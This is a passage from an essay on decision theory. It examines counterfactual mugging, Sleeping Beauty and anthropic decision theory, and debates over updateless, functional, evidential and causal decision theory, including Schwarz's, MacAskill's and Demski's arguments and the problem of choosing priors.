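Another of Psy-Kosh's variants involves ten people and a charity. A coin flip makes either nine of them deciders or only one. If the deciders all say "yea", the charity gets $1,000 when there are nine of them and $100 when there is one. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way. Someone who learns that they are a decider becomes 90% confident that there are nine, and values "yea" at 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910. Before anyone learned their role, "yea" was worth $550. *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* includes a reply that explains the error without any theory of copies. If all ten people guess the coin flip from their own roles, nine will always be right and one will be wrong. Half the time, the one who is wrong is the only decider. So each person's guess is right 90% of the time, but "yea" still has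 only a 50% chance of earning the charity $1,000.

The error can also appear without an experimenter. The example in *EDT with updating double counts* is a bet on a mathematical statement that seems as likely to be true as false. A calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that the statement is true. The agent can win $1 if that is correct, at the risk of losing $1,000 if it isn't. Someone who is 99% confident should risk no more than $99 to win $1. But suppose the universe is so large that many copies of the agent face this same bet, each with its own calculator, and the agent cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 99% of the copies see "true" and accept. If it is false, 1% do. An EDT agent that has updated values the bet, per copy, at

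0.99 × 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01 × $1,000 = +$0.88,

and accepts. With the original probabilities it would get 0.5 × 0.99 × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01 × $1,000, or about −$4.50. The calculator's reliability enters the first sum twice, once in the agent's confidence and once in the number of copies that bet.

### Armstrong's remedy

Armstrong developed anthropic decision theory (ADT) for problems of this kind, in which agents are unsure which of several observers they are. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she doesn't know what day it is.

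Philosophers disagree about what probability she should then give to tails. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake up and has learned nothing. "Thirders" say 2/3, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. Armstrong turns the question into a purchase. At each awakening, Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, the highest price she will pay depends both on her probability for tails and on how many purchases she thinks she is deciding:

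| Probability of tails | Purchases she counts after tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | This one | 50p |
| 1/2 | Both | 67p |
| 2/3 | This one | 67p |
| 2/3 | Both | 80p |

On Sunday, she would calculate that buying at a price of *x* pounds is worth 0.5 × 2(1 − *x*) − 0.5 × *x* = 1 − 1.5*x*, so she would want to buy at any price up to 67p. The Beauties in the two middle rows would do the same. Armstrong observes that an evidential halfer and a causal thirder generally make the same decisions, so her purchases wouldn't reveal which she was. The Beauty in the last row double-counts, so she buys at 75p and loses 12.5p on average.

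ADT replaces the disputed probability with the probabilities an outsider would give to the possible worlds, here 1/2 for each side of the coin. It still counts the effects of every decision linked to the agent's own.

Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. Suppose two identical agents believe that they will decide alike. They reason from this belief in the same way and reach the same decision, so the belief comes true. A belief that they will decide differently is not self-confirming, because they would still reason in the same way and reach the same decision. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility with that linking as a premise.

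In the green rooms, the decisions are linked because everyone who sees green gives the same answer. With the outsider's probabilities of 0.5 each, saying yes is worth −$20 on average and saying no is worth nothing. Every copy therefore says no, as the person wanted before the experiment.

In Sleeping Beauty, the most Beauty will pay depends on what she values. If she cares about the average winnings of her two selves instead of the total, buying is worth 0.5 × (1 − *x*) − 0.5 × *x*, and her limit falls to 50p. If she is selfish, her limit is 50p or 67p, depending on how she identifies herself with other versions of Beauty. Armstrong therefore thinks some of the dispute over probabilities is really about how much the copies care for one another.

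He calls ADT the anthropic version of UDT. He claims that agents that follow it gain something in these problems, but not that it is the ideal theory of rational choice. ADT also needs an agreed way to divide the gains when the agents aren't identical.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* disagrees with some people's conclusion from the double counting that nobody should update on evidence about their own place in the world. It argues that such updates have their own justification as rules of belief, and that a poor fit with EDT is no reason to give them up. The green rooms example partly supports this. A copy can be right to be 90% confident of heads, as long as it doesn't multiply that confidence by the whole group's winnings. But an agent that keeps this belief needs some other rule for turning it into action.

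An agent can also avoid the double count by updating in a weaker way. It rules out only the worlds where nobody has its current observation, and leaves the relative weights of the others alone. Somebody wakes up in a green room whether the coin lands heads or tails, so both keep a probability of 0.5 and an EDT agent says no. According to a comment on *EDT with updating double counts*, such an agent acts updatelessly anyway in a large and sufficiently random universe, where every observation occurs somewhere. The comment calls the remaining update unnecessary, and cites work by Vincent Conitzer (2017) showing that EDT combined with a rule of this family can accept a series of bets over time that is certain to lose money. In a small universe, the weaker update still matters in counterfactual mugging. Unless Omega's prediction contains someone who sees tails, nobody in the heads world has the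 agent's observation, so the agent rules that world out and keeps its $100.

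## Is it rational to pay for the sake of a world known not to be actual?

In Nesov's description, the agent first hears of Omega's game after the coin has landed tails, has promised nothing, and is sure that it isn't a simulation. If only one world is real, paying will leave the agent $100 poorer, and nobody will ever receive the $10,000.

People who disagree about whether the agent should pay still agree that a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss, that paying now loses $100, and that an agent able to bind itself to pay beforehand should have done so. They disagree about which of these facts gives the agent a reason to act once Omega asks for the money.

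### Which agents to count

Defenders of paying often point out that, over many plays of Omega's game, payers finish well ahead of refusers. If people who follow a theory of rational choice predictably end up poorer than people who ignore it, something seems wrong with the theory.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He doubts that FDT agents do better, because the answer depends on how one measures success. His objections also bear on UDT, since both theories ignore what the agent has observed when they rank its options. In Omega's game, the two ways of measuring success come out like this:

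| Agents compared | Average for payers | Average for refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who plays | +$4,950 | $0 |
| Only those whom Omega asks for money | −$100 | $0 |

Schwarz's own example is blackmail. Someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin them if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is very good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely worth blackmailing. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because the victim already faces blackmail and can no longer avoid it.

 

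He also admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from premises that the other accepts.

Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to ask how an agent's dispositions affect the choices it will face. An engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime should ask this, but the answer depends on the environment. If somebody gives FDT agents worse options than everyone else, the engineer shouldn't build one. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair, but Schwarz finds no independent test of fairness on which FDT always comes out ahead. A defender of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the payoff depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

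He adds a case in which following FDT makes a man's life worse. The man is deciding whether to have children. They would make him miserable, and he knows this, but he would rather be miserable than not exist, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a childless life is worth 10, a life with children 4, and never existing 0, and that father and son choose alike with probability 0.8. Before he takes his existence into account, having children is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and not having them is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. If he updates on the fact that he exists, he compares 4 with 10 and stays childless. If he is updateless, he has children, giving up 6 for the sake of worlds in which he would never have been born.

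A defender can answer that his policy still has the higher average if the average includes the cases where he doesn't exist. Whether it should include them is the same question as whether an agent who has seen tails should still count the heads case.

Paying Omega is in one way harder to defend than refusing blackmail. A policy of refusing makes blackmail rare, so people who follow it seldom suffer for it. But a policy of paying Omega doesn't make tails any less likely, and half of the people who follow it lose $100.

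Appealing to results can't settle the matter, because each side measures them in a way that supports its own theory. An agent will choose to update if it ranks decision rules by how well they do in each situation, given what it would know there. But if it ranks them by how well it now expects them to do in future, it will choose an updateless rule for any game whose result it hasn't yet learned.

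### A certain loss

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill states the case against paying as a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. The principle is that an agent that is certain what each of its options would bring should take the one that brings the most. After tails, the agent is certain that paying brings −$100 and refusing brings $0.

His test case is called Bomb. A long-dead predictor has set out two open boxes, Left and Right, and the agent must take one. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but the agent can see that the box contains a bomb, which will burn the agent to death if it takes Left. The predictor put the bomb there only if she expected the agent to take Right, and she is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. Under FDT, the agent should take Left.

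Judged from the prior, an agent whose policy is to take Left dies with probability 10⁻²⁴, and one whose policy is to take Right pays about $100. If the agent values its life at *V* dollars, Left is the better policy when 10⁻²⁴ × *V* is less than 100, that is, when *V* is below 10²⁶. The agent then has to take Left even when it sees the bomb there.

Defenders reply that people with this policy almost never see a bomb, and that ordinary people accept far larger risks of death to save $100. The example may also horrify partly because readers doubt the predictor's reliability, even though the example stipulates it. If an agent values its life at $10 million and thinks there is a small chance that the predictor simply placed bombs at random, half of the time, then the expected cost of taking Left is $5 million times that chance. Once the chance exceeds about 1 in 50,000, this is more than the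 $100 saved, and even an updateless agent takes Right. Nobody who met such a predictor could be sure enough of her record to put the chance below that.

Neither reply helps with Omega. Payers lose money half the time, and the loss doesn't depend on any doubt about how the game works.

Another reply is that many people already reject the thought behind Guaranteed Payoffs when they take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. They do so knowing that a friend who could see inside that box would tell them to take both, whatever was in it. If they can ignore that advice, they need a reason to treat it as binding once they see the contents themselves.

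An EDT agent can accept Guaranteed Payoffs, take one box when it can't see inside, and refuse to pay Omega. Without having seen inside the box, it expects on its present evidence that taking one box will leave it with about a million real dollars, whereas paying Omega leaves it with $100 less on any evidence it has.

### Commitments that nobody made

Suppose an agent that updates pays $50 before the toss for a contract that forces it to pay when asked. Its expected gain is then $4,900. An agent that would pay without a contract has an expected gain of $4,950, and it also does well when no contract is for sale. It seems odd for a rational agent to spend money on restraining its later self when the two want the same things and the later self has made no mistake.

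The critic replies that wishing it had signed a contract doesn't give the agent the ordinary reason to pay that a contract would. The wish is also an odd one to act on after tails, because by the agent's current probabilities, the best news would be that it had never committed to paying. An agent that behaves as if it had committed to paying Omega loses $100, whereas in Newcomb's problem, an agent that behaves as if it had committed to taking one box usually finds $1,000,000 inside.

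Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argue in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004) that an agent can suffer from being unable to bind itself without being irrational. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one by one. Each slice makes her slightly better off, but if she eats infinitely many she will lose Eden, which matters far more. No single slice determines whether she eats finitely or infinitely many, so she has a reason to eat each one, and by eating them all she loses Eden. She would do better if she could bind herself to stop, but they don't conclude that any of her choices was irrational.

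The example undermines the inference from "this agent would have gained by binding itself" to "this agent reasons badly". But Eve has no best policy, since for any finite number of slices, taking one more would be better. Omega's game does have a best policy, judged by the prior, and the agent can carry it out with one easy act. So an agent that refuses to pay can't defend itself, as Eve can, by saying that every policy open to it was worse than some other.

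Critics also distinguish the value of a disposition from the rationality of the acts it produces. If someone offered $1,000,000 to anybody who sincerely believed that seven is even, people would have an excellent reason to acquire the belief, but it would still be false. Schwarz says decision theorists have long accepted that people can benefit from being irrational. On this view, Omega's reward makes it worth being willing to throw away $100, but doesn't make throwing it away sensible.

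The comparison with belief is imperfect, because the truth about seven doesn't depend on who gets the prize, while the rationality of an act is supposed to depend partly on how well things go for people who act that way. Omega also rewards agents that would pay, not agents in a particular state of mind, and an agent that makes an exception whenever it is actually asked would not pay. The critic can grant all of this and still say that paying is irrational.

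Schwarz suggests that an agent can also be made to do well in blackmail by changing what it wants. A CDT agent with a strong sense of pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay, and a CDT agent that cares about its twin cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. He points out that evolution may have given people such motives, and says that for a world like ours he would build a CDT agent that cares about others.

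A CDT agent with a taste for honouring good bets could pay Omega too. But it would be paying for the satisfaction of having honoured the bet, which it gets in the actual world. The designer would also have to get the strength of the taste right. It must outweigh the loss of $100 when the reward is $10,000 but not when the reward is $50, because risking $100 to win $50 was never worth it. To get every such case right, the agent would have to repeat UDT's calculation.

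### What one possible self owes another

One can also defend paying as a kind of fairness between two parties, the agent after heads and the agent after tails, each with a 50% chance of being the real one. The tails self can give up $100 so that the heads self gets $10,000. If their welfare counts equally, the total is higher when the tails self pays.

But after tails the heads self doesn't exist, and nobody receives the money. Even if it did exist, this would only be an argument for generosity. Somebody who declines to give $100 so that a stranger can have $10,000 may be selfish, but selfishness isn't usually considered a failure of reasoning. Refusing may just show that the agent doesn't care about worlds that aren't real.

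The argument is much stronger if both selves have something to gain, as they would if Omega asked for $100 whichever way the coin landed and paid $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after either result | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Refuse after either result | $0 | $0 |

Here the agent that always pays is $9,900 richer in the actual world, whichever way the coin lands. An EDT agent also pays, despite updating, as long as it takes its response to tails as good enough evidence of what its response to heads would have been. A CDT agent refuses because it treats Omega's prediction about the other result as fixed.

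Viewed as a trade between the agent's two possible selves, Nesov's game is one-sided, because the tails self pays and the heads self gets all the benefits. A selfish tails self would drop out once it learned which self it was. A defender of paying therefore has to say that the agent should care about both selves, or that it should be bound by a bargain it would have struck before it learned how the coin landed.

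### Two questions with two answers

Perhaps both sides are right, because they are answering different questions. MacAskill describes a "global" form of CDT that evaluates acts, dispositions and kinds of person, each by its consequences. On this view, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates. Similarly, the right policy would be to pay Omega, even though the right act would be to refuse.

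According to Abram Demski's essay *coherent care*, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann holds a similar view, and Cole Wyeth goes further by treating the theories of actions, policies and agents as separate fields. On this account UDT and EDT don't compete. UDT applies EDT's test to policies rather than to actions, so we should expect the two theories to disagree sometimes.

A related proposal keeps UDT's recommendations but drops the claim that they are rational in the decision-theoretic sense. The agent makes a general promise to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to, then pays Omega out of loyalty to its past self, much as someone might get up at six because they told themselves the night before that they would. This is easier to accept than the claim that giving up $100 for nothing maximises anything.

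Neither version fully justifies paying in Nesov's puzzle. An agent that has seen tails and updated rejects even the *policy* of paying, so the distinction between acts and policies isn't enough by itself. An agent that never made the general promise has no past self to be loyal to. There may never have been a time when it knew the rules of the game but not the result, in which case it would have to cooperate with a self that it never was.

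The disagreement matters beyond the meaning of the word "rational", because someone deciding whether to hand over $100 wants one answer. Telling them that the policy is good and the act is bad doesn't give them one.

### Demski's case against the truce

*coherent care* argues that the two questions can't be separated so neatly. Demski starts from what a decision theorist is trying to do. An adviser meets someone who already has beliefs, values and a set of available actions. Demski calls this a decision point. A designer has to build a decision procedure, a rule that returns an action for every decision point, and then see how it performs in a decision problem.

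A decision problem, in his sense, is a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world, possibly with some randomness. It has no access to the procedure's source code, but it can query the procedure at any number of decision points. Omega's game queries it once after tails, to determine whether the agent pays, and once after heads, to make the prediction.

Demski thinks the designer's definition is better because it can show when a problem doesn't make sense for a given agent. His example is the Smoking Lesion, in which a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. A CDT agent that likes smoking will smoke. If it knows it follows CDT, it knows it would smoke with or without the lesion, so the statistics about smokers can't be true of agents like it. The case is consistent as a decision point, since somebody could have those beliefs, but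 not as a decision problem, because the beliefs don't match what happens when a CDT agent is put into it.

Demski calls a problem calibrated for an agent when the agent's beliefs match the facts, and he considers two definitions. Under *observation calibration*, the agent's beliefs must equal the true probabilities given its observation. Omega's game meets this definition because the coin landed tails in every world where the observation of tails is true, so the agent is right to be certain of it. Omega also consults the agent's procedure about this observation after heads, but that case doesn't count because the observation is false.

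*Subjective-state calibration* requires the agent's beliefs to be right on average over all the occasions when it is consulted in the same state of mind. Omega's game as stated fails this requirement, because the coin landed heads in half of the runs where Omega consults an agent certain of tails. To meet it, Omega would have to consult an agent that gives heads a probability of one half and knows that it may exist only in Omega's prediction. That agent would pay even if it updates, like the agent that thinks it might be a simulation.

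Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, though he allows that the two may be equally general. If we also judge procedures by their average performance, paying is better, and there is no separate evaluation of actions that favors refusing.

David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, had argued against such a requirement because he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, including those who don't know themselves well. Demski answers that a designer wouldn't put such flaws into an agent on purpose. He admits real agents are often miscalibrated, and sees calibration as a stand-in for a proper account of how agents learn.

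The calibration argument is persuasive as an account of what a decision problem is, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent should pay. That conclusion comes from judging procedures by their average performance. Schwarz could accept Demski's definition, run every procedure through Omega's game, and then compare only the runs in which Omega asks for money.

Another of Demski's arguments addresses the reconciling view more directly. An agent in nature is a large collection of parts and activities that serve common purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and its heart pumps blood. With some exceptions, an agent's parts don't work against each other, and good advice shouldn't make them do so. If the advice is "commit to paying" before the toss and "get out of it if you can" after tails, an agent that follows it will spend money on a contract and later on a lawyer to escape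 it.

*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, also by Schwarz, takes the opposite view of how an agent's decisions are related. It discusses a two-stage case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which the agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. Before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

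| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The predictor is very reliable, so an agent that has decided about the boxes will bet "right". On the form of CDT that Schwarz favours, it takes one box and expects to end up with $125. But if the agent could choose a whole plan, CDT would never recommend this one, because the plan in the bottom row pays $50 more whatever the predictor expected. The agent learns nothing relevant between the two stages, and its desires don't change.

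Schwarz isn't troubled by the mismatch, because he thinks the agent controls only what it does now and should treat its future acts like those of another agent. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma can do badly together even though each chose correctly. The mismatch doesn't lose the agent money here, because with a reliable predictor those who take one box and bet "right" usually collect $125.

So the disagreement about Omega is partly about what an agent is. Demski thinks a set of choices that can't cooperate is hardly one agent, while Schwarz sees a person at different times as being in the same position as several people, except that the person's aims usually stay the same.

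Demski's principle is also weaker than it looks. Under one definition he suggests, a procedure involves infighting if another procedure would be better as judged from every decision point, or better from some and worse from none. In the game where Omega asks after either result, paying is better as judged from both decision points, so refusing counts as infighting. In Nesov's game, switching from refusing to paying is worse as judged by the agent that has seen tails, so the principle doesn't rule out refusing.

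Demski accepts something close to this. He suggests that an agent can be uncertain about what it ought to care about, as well as about the facts. If it wants good outcomes only in the real world, the result of Omega's coin settles part of what it cares about, and it may refuse to pay. An agent that has completely settled its values in advance pays. Demski says this picture isn't fully worked out, but it means his argument leaves room for some agents that update, as he intended.

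He also concedes that UDT must be given a prior, whereas CDT and EDT can work from the decision point alone. Suppose Omega's coin had been weighted to land tails 99.5% of the time. Paying would have been worth 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50, so an updateless agent should refuse. Yet once an agent has seen tails, it has the same options and the same beliefs about the world whether the coin was fair or weighted, except for what it remembers about the odds. UDT therefore needs the prior to distinguish the two cases, and no single prior gives the best procedure for every problem. Demski calls this "a real cost of UDT", and choosing the prior raises its own difficulties.

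### Branches that can no longer occur

Economists and philosophers had argued about a similar issue for decades before Dai's post, using ordinary gambles that involve no predictor. Suppose someone has an 11% chance of getting to choose between $1,000,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5,000,000, and otherwise gets nothing. Before they know whether they will get to choose, their options are an 11% chance of $1,000,000 and a 10% chance of $5,000,000, and many people prefer the second. But many of the same people would take the certain million if they reached the choice.

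Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) distinguishes three ways of handling such a conflict. A myopic chooser plans to gamble and then takes the million. A sophisticated chooser foresees this, treats the plan to gamble as unavailable, and may pay to have it enforced. A resolute chooser makes the plan and carries it out because it was the plan. McClennen defends resolute choice, partly because the resolute chooser doesn't have to pay for enforcement. An updateless agent behaves much like a resolute one, but it doesn't need to have actually made a plan.

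The resolute chooser rejects a principle called separability: what an agent should choose at any point is what it should choose if the whole problem had started there. Branches that chance has already closed off make no difference. Peter Hammond, in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), built this into his account of what it means to judge acts by their consequences. He used it to derive the independence axiom, one of the main assumptions behind expected utility. The core of the derivation is short:

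1. If some event happens, the agent will choose between A and B. If it doesn't happen, the agent gets C.
2. By separability, the agent's choice after the event depends only on A and B, whatever C would have been.
3. By dynamic consistency, the agent prefers in advance the plan that it will actually carry out.
4. So if it prefers A to B, it must also prefer "A if the event happens, otherwise C" to "B if the event happens, otherwise C", for every C. This is the independence axiom.

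People who would plan to gamble but later take the million violate the axiom, so they must give up separability or dynamic consistency. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina says they should give up separability, because a risk someone has already borne can still matter to them even though the outcome they risked didn't happen.

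His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. If only future outcomes mattered, she would have to agree, and the same would be true after every later toss. She can sensibly refuse because Benjamin already had his chance in the first toss.

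An opponent can answer that the example doesn't threaten separability, because "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "Abigail gets the treat because her mother chose her", and the mother can now bring about the better one. This reply resembles giving a CDT agent a preference for honouring bets. If an outcome can include its own history, almost any choice is consistent with separability. Nesov rules out this reply by making money the only thing at stake.

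Unlike Machina's agents, an updateless agent obeys the independence axiom in its preferences between policies, because it maximises expected utility over them. The axiom covers plans that lead to the same C if the event doesn't happen. The plans in Omega's game don't, because an agent that would pay after tails gets $10,000 after heads, and one that would refuse gets nothing. Where C is the same, as the dry world was for the walker in the rain, it cancels and the agent chooses as if the problem had started at the point of choice. An updateless agent therefore takes a closed branch into account only if its choice affects what would have happened there, whereas Machina's agents can take one into account even when their choice has no effect on it.

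Hammond's argument doesn't apply directly to Omega's game either, because it concerns ordinary decision trees, in which what an agent does on one branch can't alter the payoffs on another. If one extends separability to the game anyway, it gives the critic's verdict that the agent should refuse, just as it should if the coin could never have landed heads. But beforehand, everybody prefers the policy of paying, so anyone who accepts this verdict has to give up dynamic consistency.

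If UDT's defenders reject separability, they can't use Hammond's argument to justify the expected-utility sum that UDT's calculation depends on. They need another argument for the independence axiom, such as the claim that preferences between complete policies should obey it directly. Critics need another justification for updating, because the usual one relies on dynamic consistency, which they give up.

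### Dai's second thoughts

In September 2023, fourteen years after proposing the theory, Dai published *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Yudkowsky worked on FDT, might have interested more academic philosophers if it had presented this line of work as a source of new puzzles rather than a clear advance. He was no longer sure UDT was on the right track.

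The first puzzle on his list concerns indexical values, values that involve words such as "I", "here" and "now". Wanting less pain for *me* is indexical, unlike wanting less pain in the world.

Suppose a selfish person will be copied overnight, and copy 1 will be able to give up $10 so that copy 2 gets $100. Tonight the person expects to wake up as either copy with equal probability, so they value this at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 and would like copy 1 to do it. In the morning copy 1 learns which copy it is, values the same act at −$10, and keeps the money. The value changes because "I" now refers only to copy 1, not because copy 1 has learned anything surprising about the world, since the person already knew that both copies would wake up.

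Dai writes that UDT avoids the problem by assuming it away. Its utility function takes complete histories of the world as input, and these don't include any fact about which person is "me". The function can favour copy 1 over copy 2, but it has to do so from the start, and the preference can't change when one of them wakes up. Humans, however, do seem to have values that depend on which person is "me". Dai had discussed the problem in an earlier post, *Where do selfish values come from?* One option is to create the agent with a fixed utility function that includes a detailed description of that agent. Another is to let the utility function change as the agent makes observations, which brings the inconsistency back.

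Some of Dai's readers thought that a rational agent would remove the conflict. Copies that disagree in this way resemble a person with hyperbolic discounting, and in both cases it makes sense to agree on a compromise beforehand. That is good advice for the person on the night before the copying, but if Copy 1 never agreed to anything, it is in the same position as Nesov's agent after the coin lands tails.

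Selfishness gives that agent a better reason to refuse than Guaranteed Payoffs does. If it wants money for itself in the world it is in, then it learns from seeing tails which world's money it wants. It can keep the probability of heads at one half in its calculation and still place no value on the $10,000 in the heads world. An updateless agent with a fixed utility function would treat this as a change of values and reject it, but it may accurately describe what a human wanted all along.

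Another of Dai's puzzles weakens the argument that any agent would choose to become updateless. In a large population, 90% of agents follow UDT and 10% follow CDT. They are paired at random to play the prisoner's dilemma once, and nobody can tell which theory anyone else follows. If the UDT agents cooperate because most of the others will do the same, then with the payoffs used earlier each gets 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 on average. A CDT agent defects and gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. It would not choose to become a UDT agent, because it would lose utility in the actual world.

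The rest of the list covers where an agent's preferences about its copies come from, how to define what would follow from a different decision, how agents should deal with each other when each wants to commit first, and how humans could use a theory that assumes access to one's own source code. Dai, who had mostly stopped working on decision theory by then, knew of no definitive solution to any of these problems.

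## Which prior should the agent use, and can it still learn?

A bad prior does more lasting damage to an updateless agent than to one that updates. Suppose the walker with the umbrella starts out giving some weight to a world where the sky is green. If the walker updates, that weight drops to zero the first time they look up and see blue. An updateless walker never changes that weight. This does no harm if nothing in the green-sky world depends on what the walker does here. But if somebody there would reward the walker for never carrying an umbrella here, the walker may get wet to earn that reward, and seeing more blue sky will not reduce the weight they give it.

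### Rival predictors

No-mega, the being that pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega, shows how easily this can happen. Some critics use it to argue that UDT doesn't tell the agent to pay Omega. They say that before the agent meets either being, it has no reason to think one is more likely than the other, so it should give No-mega's world half the weight and each side of Omega's coin a quarter.

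| Policy | Omega, heads (0.25) | Omega, tails (0.25) | No-mega (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | $0 | +$2,475 |
| Refuse after tails | $0 | $0 | +$10,000 | +$5,000 |

Meeting Omega doesn't change these weights for an updateless agent, so it keeps the $100.

Defenders of paying can answer that anyone can invent a rival for any conclusion. For example, a third being might pay $50,000 to those who would pay Omega. If the agent has no idea which of these beings are likelier, their incentives may roughly cancel, so the agent can decide based on Omega's offer alone. But they cancel only if the weights balance, and nobody has shown that they would.

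A better answer appeals to simplicity. People usually fix the agent's prior as part of the thought experiment, but an agent outside one would need something broader. A common candidate is the universal prior, which covers every world a computer program could generate and gives more weight to shorter programs. According to a comment quoted in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, an agent with this prior pays because the prior makes beings like Omega likelier than beings like No-mega. One reason to expect this is that No-mega reacts to what the agent would do in Omega's game, so a full description of No-mega has to include that game.

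Under the universal prior, each extra bit of description roughly halves a world's weight. With the payoffs above, paying is better if No-mega's world has less than 49.5% of the weight of Omega's. If No-mega's world takes one more bit to describe than Omega's, it has 50% of the weight, which is just too much for the agent to pay, but with two more bits it has 25% and the agent pays.

The size of the reward matters as much as the weight. A being that pays $10 trillion for refusing Omega would need only about one two-billionth of Omega's weight to change the answer. Its description would have to be about 31 bits longer to push its weight below that, but changing "ten thousand" to "ten trillion" adds far fewer. An updating agent has a similar problem with promises it can't test, such as a heaven for people who never eat apples, but it has to consider only the heavens compatible with what it has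 seen. An updateless agent also has to consider promises made in worlds it knows are not its own.

### Lizard World

Demski generalizes the problem in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He points out that when people say UDT pays Omega, they are assuming that nothing else in the agent's prior affects the decision. His counterexample is Lizard World, where lizards value updating for its own sake and richly reward any visitor whose policy agrees with an updating decision theory. The agent's prior gives a 50% chance of ending up there and 50% of ending up on Earth.

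Suppose the agent ends up on Earth and Omega asks it for $100. Paying is worth $4,950 if only Earth counts, but it forfeits the lizards' reward. The agent will refuse if the reward is large enough for the weight it gave to the lizards:

| Prior weight of Lizard World | Reward above which the agent refuses Omega |
|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 |
| 1% | about $490,000 |
| One in a million | about $4.95 billion |

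These numbers won't change even if the agent lives on Earth for decades without seeing a lizard. The prior may also include lizards who punish updating. If they exactly balanced the others, the agent could ignore both kinds, but that seems unlikely unless someone designed the prior that way.

An agent that wants to learn what kind of world it lives in has to start with a broad prior, since it can't learn that it is in a world it gave no weight to. A broad prior also gives weight to absurd possibilities. These do fairly little harm to an updating agent, because evidence rules out most of them. An updateless agent keeps giving them their original weight, so they affect its choices whenever their outcomes depend on its policy.

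An analyst can avoid this and get the answer "pay" by giving the agent a prior that includes the rules of Omega's game but not the result of the toss. Nesov's agent was never in that state of knowledge, since it learned the rules and the result together. Examples normally leave out stray possibilities. Newcomb's problem, for instance, omits the chance of a refrigerator falling on the boxes. But a working agent has nobody to decide for it which facts to set aside. Demski says that turning a described situation into a sensible prior for UDT is a large part of the work and deserves study in its own right.

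### The same coin every week

The same essay opens with a version of counterfactual mugging that doesn't involve lizards. A week after the agent pays its first $100, Omega returns, explains that it is using the same coin toss, and asks for another $100. It will do this every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would instead have given the agent $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid after tails.

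An updateless agent pays every time, because each payment is worth the same $4,950 to it as the first one. It hands over $5,200 a year and the total grows without limit. Demski supposes that the agent can afford this, that a dollar is always worth the same to it, and that later weeks count for less, so that the sums stay finite. If each week counts for 0.1% less than the one before, the payments have a present value of $100,000 and the rewards after heads would have had one of $10 million. The policy of always paying is then worth

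0.5 × 10,000,000 − 0.5 × 100,000 = $4.95 million.

Demski expects that many readers would gladly pay in the first week but feel foolish by the hundredth, after giving up $10,000 for the sake of a heads world that never existed.

I don't think repetition adds an argument against paying. The agent was certain of tails in the first week and learns nothing more about the coin in the next ninety-nine. Someone who pays every week for the remaining fifty years of their life will lose $260,000, but would have gained $26 million if the coin had landed heads. This is Nesov's bet at 2,600 times the stakes, and someone who accepted the smaller bet has no obvious point at which to stop paying.

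The example does show how an agent behaves if it never treats a fact as settled. If Omega instead tossed a new coin each week, an agent that always pays could expect to lose about $5,000 after tails and collect about $500,000 after heads over a hundred weeks, all in the actual world. It could learn from experience that paying is a good policy. With a single coin that landed tails, it could only ever observe losses.

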